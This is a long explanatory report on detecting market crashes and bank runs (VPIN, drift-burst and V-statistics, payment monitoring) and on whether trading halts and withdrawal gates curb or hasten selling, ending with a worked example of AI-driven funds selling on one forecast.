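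Wu, Song and Simon get better results in *Sensitivity Analysis of the VPIN Metric*. They tried many settings for VPIN on 66 months of trading in 94 futures contracts and cut its false-positive rate from 20% to 2%. But they counted an alarm as correct if the price then moved more than in a random period of the same length, and a simple measure of current volatility could also pass that test. Andersen and Bondarenko argue that searching through thousands of settings picks out the version of VPIN closest to plain volatility. The best settings also looked only about 1% to 5% of a day's trading ahead, which gives a few minutes' notice on a busy day rather than two hours.

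VPIN's percentile levels can also make alarms seem rarer than they are. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so the top 1% of readings could be spread over as many as half of all days. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer version reached its 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. Even if it caught every crash in a market with one every 500 days, only about one alarm in 15 would be right. VPIN's developers once gave the example of a rule that would pause trading at the 90% level, which VPIN reached on about one day in six.

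### VPIN as a trigger for trading halts

In 2012 a report from Britain's Government Office for Science called for circuit breakers that respond to early-warning signals as well as to prices. *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) tested whether VPIN could provide such a signal. Spain's stock exchange halts a share for about five minutes when a trade is about to take place outside set price limits, and the paper covered 6,740 of these halts in 45 shares between 2002 and 2013. A VPIN warning began when the measure reached its 99% level and ended when it fell back to 85%.

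Abad and colleagues tried 840 versions of VPIN, and the warnings covered only 4.5% to 9.9% of the halts. Most warnings also came when trading was no harder than usual. The gap between buying and selling prices was rarely abnormal after a warning, and the number of waiting orders did not change significantly. Halts during a warning had fewer waiting orders than other halts, and trades moved the price further. Most of this difference disappeared once they allowed for how volatile the share had already been.

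The low hit rate is partly due to what triggered the halts. More than half came from a limit on the price change since the last trade, which a single large order can breach if few orders are waiting. No measure of the past day's trading could have predicted such an order. But the false alarms count against VPIN whatever caused the halts, and Abad and colleagues recommend that exchanges keep their price limits.

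Other researchers look at waiting orders instead of completed trades. Ferreruela and Martín, in *Informed trading, investor beliefs consensus and volatility*, compared VPIN with the slope of the order book for 32 large Spanish companies in 2019 and 2020. The slope is steeper when waiting orders cluster closer to the current price. A steep slope was a much better sign of calm trading ahead than a low VPIN. This makes sense, because a given sale moves the price less when the slope is steep. The E-mini's order book had also thinned before the worst of the 2010 crash.

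Ferreruela and Martín were predicting ordinary changes in volatility, and a thin order book does not mean that a crash is coming. They also found that volatility flattens the order book's slope, so part of the signal may come from volatility that has already begun.

### Spotting a crash while it is happening

*The drift burst hypothesis* (Christensen, Oomen and Renò, 2020) tests whether the price is moving in one direction more steadily than would be expected by chance, which is easier than prediction.

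Over a few minutes, almost all price movement is noise. Suppose a share index rises by 6% a year on average and has an annual volatility of 15%. In five minutes the trend adds about 0.0003%, while a typical random move is about 0.1%, which is about 350 times as large. In a drift burst, the trend briefly becomes so steep that it outweighs the noise.

The test statistic is

T = √(h ÷ K) × (estimated trend ÷ estimated volatility),

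where h is the length of the recent period used, and K is a constant that depends on how much weight the latest trades get. If every price change in the period gets the same weight, this simplifies to

T = sum of price changes ÷ √(sum of squared price changes).

T is −10 if the price falls 1% in 100 equal steps, but only about −1 if it falls 1% in a single jump and the other 99 changes are small and cancel out. If 60 of 100 equal steps are down and 40 are up, T is −2. Making every step ten times larger leaves T unchanged, so high volatility alone does not set off the test.

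In normal trading, T follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Christensen and colleagues recalculated it every five seconds, thousands of times a day, so values of 3 would often occur by chance. They therefore used thresholds of 4 or higher. The calculation uses only past prices, so an exchange could run it live.

They applied the test to six heavily traded futures contracts from 2012 to 2017, and from 2010 for the E-mini. They found about one drift burst a week on average. Most moved the price by 0.25% to 2%, and only a handful by 3% to 8%. The table counts bursts with T above 4.5 or below −4.5.

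| Futures contract | Drift bursts | Share that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 615 | 66% |
| Crude oil | 667 | 70% |
| E-mini (American shares) | 202 | 71% |
| Gold | 542 | 78% |
| American government bonds | 46 | 72% |
| Corn | 29 | 86% |
| All | 2,101 | 71% |

A burst counts as reversed if the price moved the other way over the next five minutes, which would happen about half the time by chance. The price also recovered only about 23% of the move on average in that time, so the table does not show that seven in ten bursts were full flash crashes.

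Among the steepest quarter of E-mini falls, those with the heaviest trading rebounded by 0.43% in the next five minutes, compared with 0.14% for those with the lightest. This fits the idea that buyers demand a discount for absorbing a rush of sales and profit when prices recover afterward. But the heaviest group has only about 16 falls and may include 6 May 2010, so one extreme day could account for much of the gap.

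An exchange using this test would learn that a price was falling abnormally fast, but not whether it would recover. The exchange would also get little warning. On 6 May 2010, the steepest part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, less than the five-minute period over which Christensen and colleagues measure the trend.

### Telling an overshoot from a lasting fall

Flora and Renò built their test for telling a flash crash from a repricing on this statistic. Their V-statistic multiplies the T for the period just before a chosen moment by the T for the period just after it:

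V = √h × T before × T after.

With time measured so that h equals 1, it works like this.

| Price path | T before | T after | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep fall, then a steep rise | −5 | +4 | −20 |
| Steep fall, then settles at the lower price | −5 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Steep fall that continues | −5 | −4 | +20 |
| Ordinary ups and downs | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Only the first path gives a large negative V. To set the threshold, Flora and Renò simulate thousands of days with the same volatility as the real day but no trend, and measure how negative V becomes by chance.

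V reached −24.6 at the bottom of the crash on 6 May 2010. The estimated probability that volatility alone would produce such a value is 0.006%. At the low point of the first Covid wave, on 23 March 2020, V was negative but within the range of chance, whether measured over five minutes or more than 40 hours. The test also detected 12 of 14 sudden price swings for which American regulators had penalised the bank Merrill Lynch. The two it missed consisted of only one or two trades.

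The second T uses prices from after the turn, so the test cannot work during the fall. For 6 May, Flora and Renò used a 1,000-second period (about 17 minutes) on each side of the low. Much of the evidence that the price had overshot therefore came from the recovery.

Slower crashes are also hard to detect in time, because they require data from a longer period. On 29 May 2018, Italian government bond prices plunged during a political crisis, and the Italian treasury sold new bonds the next day. Flora and Renò estimate that it lost about €0.45 billion because prices were too low. They used two days of data to detect that prices had fallen too far, so the full evidence would have come after the sale.

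The V-statistic is more useful after the fact, when regulators could use it to decide which trades to investigate or to count flash crashes over time. Flora and Renò found 240 sharp reversals, up or down, in the S&P 500 fund SPY between 2013 and 2020. The most extreme ones became more frequent over those years.

### What happens before a price jumps?

If trading becomes unsettled before some crashes, the build-up might serve as a warning. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, looked for such a build-up in five years of data on 300 American shares. They identified one-minute price changes more than about four times their usual size and grouped those that came close together. They left out groups that coincided with jumps in many other shares, since general economic news might explain them. Of the remaining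 106,680 groups, only about 1% started around the time of news about the company.

Price jumps that follow news have almost no build-up. Before other jumps, volatility rises gradually, starting on average as much as 75 minutes ahead. Marcaccioli and colleagues attribute this rise to feedback, in which each price change prompts some traders to act and their trades move the price again.

Volatility also fades faster after news jumps than after other jumps. The extra volatility t minutes after a jump is proportional to 1 ÷ t^p, where p is about 0.68 for news jumps and 0.40 for others. After 100 minutes, the extra volatility is about 4% of its one-minute level for news jumps and about 16% for others. One possible reason is that news resolves uncertainty, while a jump with no visible cause leaves people unsure what happened.

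The 75-minute build-up in volatility is an average over a very large number of jumps, and noise can hide it in a single share. The order book gave much less notice, thinning slightly about 15 minutes before a jump. More importantly, the study starts from jumps and looks backwards. It does not measure how often volatility builds up for an hour without a jump following, so it can't be used to estimate how many warnings would be false.

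Marcaccioli and colleagues also tried to classify individual jumps by how volatility rose beforehand, how it faded afterward, and how asymmetric the rise and fade were. Their model's AUC on unseen data was 72%, well below the AUCs for forecasting bank failure within a year. The model could not give a warning because two of its three features use data from after the jump.

News databases miss a lot, so "no news" is an unreliable label. On 24 September 2019, 248 shares jumped in the same minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which was not news about any of those companies. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted 37,452 jumps by shape alone. They used wavelets, which measure how much a series changes over short and long periods, to look for the features that varied most from jump to jump.

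The most important feature of a jump was whether volatility was higher before or after it. In about half of the jumps it was higher afterwards, which usually indicates outside news, although only 4.3% came within three minutes of a recorded news item. Aubrun and colleagues think that some of these shares were reacting to one another. In the largest groups of shares that jumped together, at least one had often been volatile beforehand while most had been calm, so its jump may have been the news that moved the rest.

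They also found an unexpected kind of jump, with a lot of activity before it and little after. Some of these "anticipatory" jumps may have come from announcements that traders were waiting for but that turned out to be dull. Others may have had no outside cause, and traders quickly dismissed them.

Any method that classifies jumps by the shape of the activity around them can misread expected or leaked news. Activity rises before the news arrives, so the jump looks as if the market produced it on its own. A forecast that reached traders a few at a time could leave the same pattern.

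### Watching payments for a run

Payment records are the nearest equivalent to order-flow data for banks. Cipriani and colleagues used a payments score with a cutoff of −5 to trace the runs of March 2023. As a daily alarm for single banks, this score would suffer from the base-rate problem. In an ordinary year, just under 0.2% of daily scores are as low as the cutoff, or about 330 across the 663 banks. The runs of March 2023 add only 24, counting each bank once for each day of its run. So even in a year with a banking panic, only about one alarm in 15 would come from a run.

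Counting alarms across all the banks works better. On an ordinary day, one or two of the 663 banks would score below −5, whereas 19 did on Monday 13 March. A supervisor who waited for ten scores that low on the same day would seldom get a false alarm, except perhaps on dates when many customers move money at once, such as tax deadlines. But this rule would miss a run on a single bank, like the one on Silicon Valley Bank the previous Thursday.

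Machine-learning detectors use the pattern of payments among all the banks together. In *Anomaly Detection in Real-Time Gross Settlement Systems* (2017), Ron Triepels, Hennie Daniels and Ronald Heijmans applied an autoencoder to data from TARGET2, which was then the euro area's system for large payments between banks. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and then tries to rebuild it. If trained on ordinary payments, it rebuilds ordinary days more accurately than unusual ones, so a large error can serve as an alarm.

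The researchers added artificial bank runs to the data, and the network detected the unexpected changes in payments. This is weaker evidence than a test on real runs, because the researchers decide what an artificial run looks like. But real runs are rare, so a detector trained to recognise them would have few examples to learn from.

All these detectors respond to money that is already leaving. A central bank using them could still learn of the outflow some hours before the public, which normally sees a bank's deposits only when the bank publishes its accounts.

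## Do trading halts and withdrawal limits stop a crash or bring it forward?

A central bank might see from payment records that a run has started, some hours before the public finds out, but an official still has to decide how to respond. A trading halt usually needs no such decision because the exchange sets the limit that triggers it in advance. Some banks and funds also set in advance the point at which they may stop paying out.

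Traders who know what price will trigger a halt can hurry to sell before the market reaches that price, which makes it fall there faster. Economists call this the magnet effect. Withdrawal limits can cause the same problem.

### The current rules

| Rule | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US, whole market | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| US, whole market | S&P 500 falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
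| US, single shares by day | Price stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5% or 10% either side of its recent average | Five-minute pause |
| US, single shares, 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Price reaches a band of about 20% | No trades outside the band, no automatic pause |
| Many European exchanges | Next trade would fall outside a set range | Auction lasting a few minutes |
| CME futures | Stop-loss orders would push the price too far | Pause of a few seconds |
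| Korea, whole market | KOSPI share index is down 8% or 15% for a minute | 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
| Korea, whole market | KOSPI falls 20% | Market closes for the day |

American regulators introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, note that the halts for 7% and 13% falls apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m.

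The bands for single shares come from the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which the exchanges filed in 2011 in response to the flash crash. A band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes, so it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost 4% every five minutes would be down 39% after an hour without ever reaching a 5% band. The market-wide limits don't have this gap, because they are measured from the previous day's close.

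American exchanges planned to start overnight share trading on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading between April and June. With so few buyers, a modest sale can move the price a long way. Sterling crashed in a similarly thin market at about midnight in London in 2016.

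The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for overnight trading. The bands are based on both the official close and the last trade by 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish results in the evening. If a share closes at $50 and drops to $47 by 7:45 p.m. after bad results, it can trade overnight between $37.60 (20% below the lower price) and $60 (20% above the higher one). For shares that close at $1 or more, the band extends at least $3 each way, so a $10 share could fall 30% before reaching the limit. An exchange can also halt a share manually, which stops trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges plan to replace these rules once they have data on overnight trading.

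European exchanges usually halt trading in one share at a time and hold an auction, in which they collect orders for a few minutes and then fill as many as possible at a single price. Some, such as Germany's Xetra, keep secret the price ranges that trigger a halt, so traders don't know exactly at what price to rush to trade ahead of one, though they can estimate the range from past halts. An EU directive that member states had to apply by September 2025 requires exchanges to publish the principles behind their limits.

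The CME's Stop Logic system, which interrupted the E-mini's fall on 6 May 2010, checks whether the stop-loss orders waiting in the market would trigger one another and move the price beyond a set distance. If so, it pauses trading for a few seconds, during which traders can still add, change or cancel orders. That day, it stopped trading when hardly any buy orders were left. By the time trading resumed five seconds later, some selling pressure had eased and new buy orders had arrived.

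The five-second pause was too short for a person to read the news, but long enough to interrupt the rapid reselling among the fastest firms' trading programs. The E-mini then recovered, but since this happened only once, nobody can say whether the price was about to turn anyway. The pause did not protect individual shares, which reached their worst prices later.

### Why selling may speed up near a limit

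*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the magnet effect with a model in which nobody panics. Two investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow. One has correct beliefs, and the other becomes too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Whoever is more optimistic at the time borrows from the other to buy more shares.

Without a halt, the share price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Suppose the optimist owns 90% of the wealth and values the share at £100, while the pessimist values it at £90. The price is then £99.

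Now suppose a halt is about to begin. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares cannot sell during the halt, and could lose everything if bad news arrives. The optimist therefore sells shares to repay the loans before trading stops. The only buyer is the pessimist, who will pay £90, so that is the price at the halt, even though the optimist has nine tenths of the wealth and thinks the share is worth £100.

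The halt does more damage when pessimists have little wealth. If the two investors had equal wealth, the price would start at £95 and fall only £5. In a falling market the pessimist is usually the one who is mistaken, so the threat of a halt also makes the better-informed investor sell.

As the limit gets closer, the optimist sells more and volatility rises, which makes the halt more likely. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, if a price has no trend, the chance that it touches a limit x% below its current level before the close is 2 × Φ(−x ÷ s), where s is the typical size of a move over the rest of the day. The table assumes that half the trading day is left.

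| Distance to the limit | Chance of a halt if daily volatility is 2% | Chance of a halt if daily volatility is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2% | 16% | 35% |
| 1% | 48% | 64% |
| 0.25% | 86% | 91% |

If fear of the halt raises volatility from 2% to 3%, the chance of a halt more than doubles when the limit is 2% away. When the limit is 0.25% away, the extra volatility makes little difference because a halt is almost certain anyway. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. They warn regulators against choosing a limit by counting how often prices fell that far before halts were introduced, because the rule itself makes such falls more common.

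In the basic model, a halt closes the market until the end of the period. An American halt triggered by a 7% fall lasts 15 minutes, so a borrower risks less by being caught in it, and the pull towards the limit should be weaker than in the model. The pull should be stronger near a limit that closes the market for the day.

In the 2017 draft, halts leave investors worse off because they can no longer share risk by trading. In the 2024 version, the effect can go either way. A halt hurts a pension fund that needs to reduce its risk after bad news, but it can help people who trade on mistaken beliefs, since they lose less when they cannot trade. Whether halts help overall depends on how much of the trading is of each kind, which is hard to measure.

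Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from its next halt. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely as the market got closer to a halt. Volatility also rose more steeply near the limit, as the model predicts.

This is hard to separate from the way markets ordinarily become more volatile after they fall, because a market close to its limit has already fallen a lot that day. Outside March 2020, the American market hardly ever came near a 7% fall in those years.

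*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) studied a type of limit that markets reach more often, the Taiwan Stock Exchange's cap on the percentage a share price could move in a day. Prices clearly sped up as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. This fits poorly with the theory that fear of being trapped drives the effect, since that fear should be strongest when prices are falling.

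### China, America and Korea

China began using a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, in a session that lasted 30 minutes including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

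The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had little time before the market shut. But traders also had other reasons to sell, as the yuan was weakening and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The index still fell about 6% on 26 January, after the halts had been removed. The rule probably hastened the selling without causing all of it.

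Before 2020, the United States had used its market-wide halt on only one day, 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow fell 350 points. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow was down 550 points and the market closed early. Regulators later changed the limits from points to percentages and set them further apart. In March 2020, a 7% fall triggered the halt four times in ten days.

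The table compares the fall at the first halt with the fall at the end of the day.

| Date | Index | Fall at first halt | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997 | Dow Jones | 4.5% | About 7% (closed early) |
| 4 January 2016 | CSI 300 | 5% | About 7% (closed early) |
| 7 January 2016 | CSI 300 | 5% | About 7% (closed early) |
| 9 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 9.5% |
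| 16 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% or more | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7% | 5.2% |
| 23 June 2026 | KOSPI | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 26 June 2026 | KOSPI | Over 8% | 5.8% |
| 7 July 2026 | KOSPI | Over 8% | 4.9% |

The market closed lower than it was at the first halt on seven of these ten days, so a pause of 15 to 30 minutes often fails to stop a fall. That doesn't prove that halts make crashes worse, since most of those days had real bad news that investors were still absorbing.

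Hui Chen, who helped create the model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 neared its limit in March 2020, so the market might have been fine without the halts. But a working group of the American exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and neither Chen nor the working group could observe the same days without halts. The index rose on the trading day after each of the four halts, but did not reach its low until 23 March.

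The most recent example is Korea, whose exchange halted KOSPI trading ten times between January and early November 2026, compared with six times in the previous 26 years. The largest fall was 12.06% on 4 March, after war broke out between the United States and Iran, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Black Tuesday'*.

On 23 June the KOSPI fell from a record high, led by the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. At 11:40 a.m. the exchange used a sidecar, a milder safeguard that stops program trading in one direction for five minutes when futures move 5%, but the index kept falling. It was down 7.44% at 2:20 p.m., according to Financial News' *"KOSPI turns pale"... Sell-side circuit breaker triggered* (2026), and 8.07% when the halt began at 2:33, according to Lim's *"It's falling too fast"... Circuit breaker triggered as KOSPI plunges* (2026). In those 13 minutes the index fell about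 twice as fast as it had on average since the opening. That fits a magnet effect, but falls also speed up when no limit is near.

After the 20-minute halt and the 10-minute auction, less than half an hour of trading was left. The index closed down 9.99%, according to both Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) and Jun's *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (2026). Jun reports that small investors bought a record 11.11 trillion won of shares, net of sales, while foreign investors sold 5.79 trillion won. An analyst told Jun that oil, the dollar and American bond yields had barely moved, and attributed the fall to investors taking profits on chip shares.

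Two trading days later the index had regained about four fifths of what it lost on the 23rd. On 26 June it fell more than 8% again, and the exchange halted trading at about 12:10 p.m., according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The index then recovered part of the loss and closed down 5.81%, as Jun (2026) reports in *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*. This halt came earlier in the day than the one on the 23rd and left buyers more time to respond, but two days are too few to tell whether the extra time explains the partial recovery.

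Funds that promise investors double the daily move in one company's shares may have added to the swings. Suppose such a fund has £100 of investors' money and holds £200 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, its holding is worth £180 and its investors have £80 left. To get back to double, it must sell £20 of shares into a falling market, leaving £160. If the shares rise, it has to buy more. Anyone who knows the fund's size can easily calculate these trades in advance. If trading is halted after a fall, the fund still has to sell but has less time to do it.

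Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) points out that five of the seven Korean halts up to 13 July came after exchanges listed funds of this kind for Samsung and SK hynix in late May. Foreign selling and margin calls also contributed, so the timing is only suggestive evidence that the funds played a part. The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) requires investors to complete a practice trading session before buying these funds.

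The Korean index fell another 5.4% the day after the trading halt of 7 July, although it had risen the day after nine of the previous twelve halts.

On 6 November the exchange stopped trading at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening, because technology shares had slumped in New York overnight. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) links the slump to fears that the American midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Investors had already had all night to think about this news. A 20-minute halt can help the exchange match orders, but it is unlikely to change many minds.

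### Does trading improve after a halt?

A trading halt can bring back buyers and hasten selling on the same day. In a fast fall, an investor who sends an order to buy cannot tell what price she will pay, so she may wait. Greenwald and Stein argued in 1991 that a halt can bring such buyers back by giving them time and information before they commit. Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that people who have to sell will do so earlier if they expect a halt, at a time when there are fewer buyers.

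Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied pauses in single shares on the American exchange Nasdaq. They found that pauses tended to break a price trend and help the market find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices grew afterwards. They also found that the rule's existence alone changed how traders behaved, and described the rule as a safety net.

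European evidence is a little more favourable on volatility. In a 2020 working paper for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues found that prices moved less after a halt than before it, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Halts usually happen at the most volatile moments, and volatility tends to fall after a peak anyway, so a before-and-after comparison overstates how much halts calm prices.

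Brugler, Linton, Noss and Pedace (2018), in *The Cross-Sectional Spillovers of Single Stock Circuit Breakers*, found that on the London Stock Exchange, halting trading in one share when the whole market was under stress helped to stop poor trading conditions spreading to other shares.

Too many halts at once can make a crash worse. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, mostly near the opening. Many funds then traded far below the value of the shares they held, because arbitrageurs who might have closed the gap could not be sure they could trade both a fund and the shares it held. The breakdown in arbitrage on 6 May 2010 may have done similar damage without being caused by halt rules.

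Korea's sidecar blocks orders from trading programs for five minutes, but other investors can keep selling. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that critics fear a rush before the limit is reached and another when the five minutes end. On 28 and 29 July the exchange used the sidecar early in the day, and both times the index kept falling until it triggered the market-wide halt. The United States dropped its own version in 1999. Lee describes an alternative in Hong Kong, where trading continues after a sharp move in a large company's shares, but only within a fixed price range for five minutes.

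Chen recommends wider limits in more volatile markets. A 7% fall is seven times a typical day's move in a market that usually moves 1% a day, but only three and a half times in one that usually moves 2%. An exchange could also pause trading when volatility itself passes a limit. That would catch violent swings that leave the price where it started, but it would not catch a slow slide like Korea's on 23 June until late in the day.

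He also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price alone. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, similarly complains that the sidecar cannot distinguish a real breakdown from a temporary imbalance caused by one large program. The poor results of VPIN as a trigger for Spanish halts suggest that such signs are hard to find.

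### Gates on money-market funds

Money-market funds take cash from companies and households, lend it out for short periods and let investors withdraw every day. In September 2008 one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, lost money on debt issued by the failed bank Lehman Brothers, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. The SEC responded with a circuit breaker for withdrawals, which took effect in October 2016.

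The rule applied to prime funds, which lend to banks and companies. If the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total, its board could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days (a gate). It could also charge investors up to 2% to withdraw. Funds had to publish the percentage daily, so anyone could see how close a fund was to the limit.

Suppose a fund holds a share w of its assets in liquid form and pays withdrawals out of them. Its liquid share falls to the 30% limit once investors have withdrawn (w − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 of the fund's money. A fund that starts at 40% can lose 14% of its money before reaching the limit, and one that starts at 32% can lose only 3%. An investor in the second fund who expects a few others to leave has good reason to withdraw today.

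In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money, or roughly $100 billion, from institutional prime money market funds open to the public. A rule let these funds temporarily block withdrawals if their liquid assets fell below a set limit. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that withdrawals sped up most at funds close to that limit, and concluded that the rule had made the run worse. Funds with less cash are also riskier for other reasons, so some of the difference would probably have appeared without the rule. No fund blocked withdrawals, and the run ended after the Federal Reserve offered to finance purchases of the funds' assets.

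Economists had warned about this before the rule took effect. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi, 2014) extended Diamond and Dybvig's model to a fund in which some investors will soon receive news about its assets. Without gates, which stop withdrawals, these investors can wait for the news and leave if it is bad. If the fund might impose a gate when the news arrives, they may do better to leave beforehand.

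Suppose an investor in a fund with a withdrawal gate thinks there is a 10% chance of bad news tomorrow. If the news comes, she has an even chance of being locked in and losing 5% of her money, so waiting costs her 0.25% on average. If leaving today costs 0.1% in lost interest, she leaves, although the fund is 90% likely to be fine and she would have waited if there were no gate.

In July 2023 the SEC abolished these gates and stopped tying fees to the 30% level. It also raised to 50% the share of assets that funds must be able to turn into cash within a week. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when a day's withdrawals, minus new investments, exceed 5% of the fund's assets, unless the cost of meeting the withdrawals is tiny.

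A withdrawal fee that covers the full cost of paying someone early can remove the reason to run. In the example of Anna and Ben, the bank could sell half the loan for £60 today and give Anna that instead of £100. The other half would still pay Ben £120 next year, so he would lose nothing by waiting. But if Anna urgently needed her money, she would get only £60, so she would lose the insurance that made the bank useful.

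### Would a bank really stop paying?

In Diamond and Dybvig's basic model, a bank that promises to stop paying out after 25 withdrawals never has to stop, because nobody runs. Ennis and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, find that if a run started anyway, officials would often choose to break the promise.

Diamond's example bank has 100 depositors, of whom 25 need their money now. If all 100 queue in random order and the bank stops paying after the first 25, only about six of the people paid need the money now. The other 19 who need it get nothing, while 19 people who could have waited are paid. Diamond measures satisfaction as 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so getting nothing is infinitely bad. A government that cares about the people left with nothing will want the bank to keep paying for longer.

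The bank can pay about 56 people before those who wait would get less than those who withdraw. By then about 14 of the 25 have their money and 11 are still in the queue, so officials are still under pressure to keep paying after running has become worthwhile. If patient depositors expect officials to give in, they have a reason to run from the start. A strict limit therefore prevents the run only if officials can commit to enforcing it.

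Withdrawal limits can be hard to maintain. In December 2001 Argentina's government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, but courts later allowed many depositors to take out more. Each exemption helped the depositor who asked for it but left less for the remaining depositors.

Officials do better when they use the closure to find out which banks are sound. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week. Inspectors decided which could reopen, and the government indicated that it would supply those banks with as much currency as they needed. Within two weeks of the reopening, people had put back more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. The stock market, which had also closed, rose 15% on its first day back.

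## Which designs would catch a crash set off by a correct forecast?

The week-long bank closure of 1933 gave inspectors time to find the sound banks and reopen them. If depositors had been acting on a correct forecast of bad loans, the inspectors would have found that the depositors were right to leave. A pause can still help then, because people often sell or withdraw more than the forecast justifies.

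### A hundred funds and one forecast

This example treats the whole stock market as a single share priced at £100. A hundred funds use similar AI models, and every model correctly forecasts that profits will drop and that the share is worth only £92. Nobody else has seen the forecast. Each fund sells 120,000 shares at an even pace over the next minute, and other investors buy 1 million shares for every £1 the price falls.

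Together the funds sell 12 million shares, which pushes the price down £12 to £88. Over the next hour more buyers arrive and the price settles at £92. So £8 of the fall is a lasting repricing and £4 is an overshoot.

A fund that trusted its forecast would refuse to sell below £92. If all of them did, the selling would stop after 8 million shares, without an overshoot. But each fund may think its own order is too small to move the price, not knowing that 99 others are sending the same one. A fund that has borrowed may have to sell at any price. Some funds may also use a program that sells a fixed number of shares whatever happens, as the mutual fund company did in 2010. The easiest safeguard to adopt is therefore a minimum price on every sell order, which funds can set themselves, but it does not help those that are forced to sell.

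Suppose the exchange halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. The price drops 20p a second, so the halt begins after 35 seconds, at £93. The funds have sold 7 million shares and have 5 million left to sell. If the exchange instead holds a short auction after a 3% fall, trading stops after 15 seconds, at £97, with 9 million shares left to sell.

During either pause, other investors can study the news. Suppose new buyers will take N million shares at £92, while other shareholders who have now heard the forecast want to sell E million more. If the existing buyers still want their shares at £92, trading resumes at about

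£(88 + N − E), up to a maximum of £92.

If no new buyers or sellers arrive, the price reopens at £88, the same low it would have reached without a pause. With 4 million shares of new buying, it reopens at £92 and the overshoot disappears. With 2 million of new buying and 4 million of new selling, it reopens at £86, lower than without a pause. Both kinds of pause lead to the same reopening price in this example, but the kind of pause affects who bears the losses.

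| | No pause | Halt at 7% | Auction at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold before trading stops | 12 million | 7 million | 3 million |
| Lowest price, with 4 million shares of new buying in a pause | £88 | £92 | £92 |
| Funds' gain compared with keeping shares worth £92 | £24 million | £31.5 million | £19.5 million |

The funds gain at the expense of investors who bought above £92. The 7% halt increases that gain, because it saves the funds from selling their last shares cheaply. The auction reduces it, because fewer people overpay before trading stops.

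Under real American rules, each large company's share usually has its own 5% price band. Most shares would therefore get stuck near £95 after about 25 seconds and pause one by one, so the market might not fall 7% in that first minute. Hundreds of separate pauses could then disrupt arbitrage between funds and the shares they hold, as happened on 24 August 2015.

### Would the warning signals notice in time?

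VPIN, the order-flow signal, averages over about a day of trading, so a one-minute sale hardly moves it. If 100 million shares trade on a normal day, each VPIN bucket holds 2 million shares, and the sale fills six of the 50 buckets in the average. Even if all six are completely one-sided, a VPIN of 0.40 rises only to 0.47, and by then the price has reached its low.

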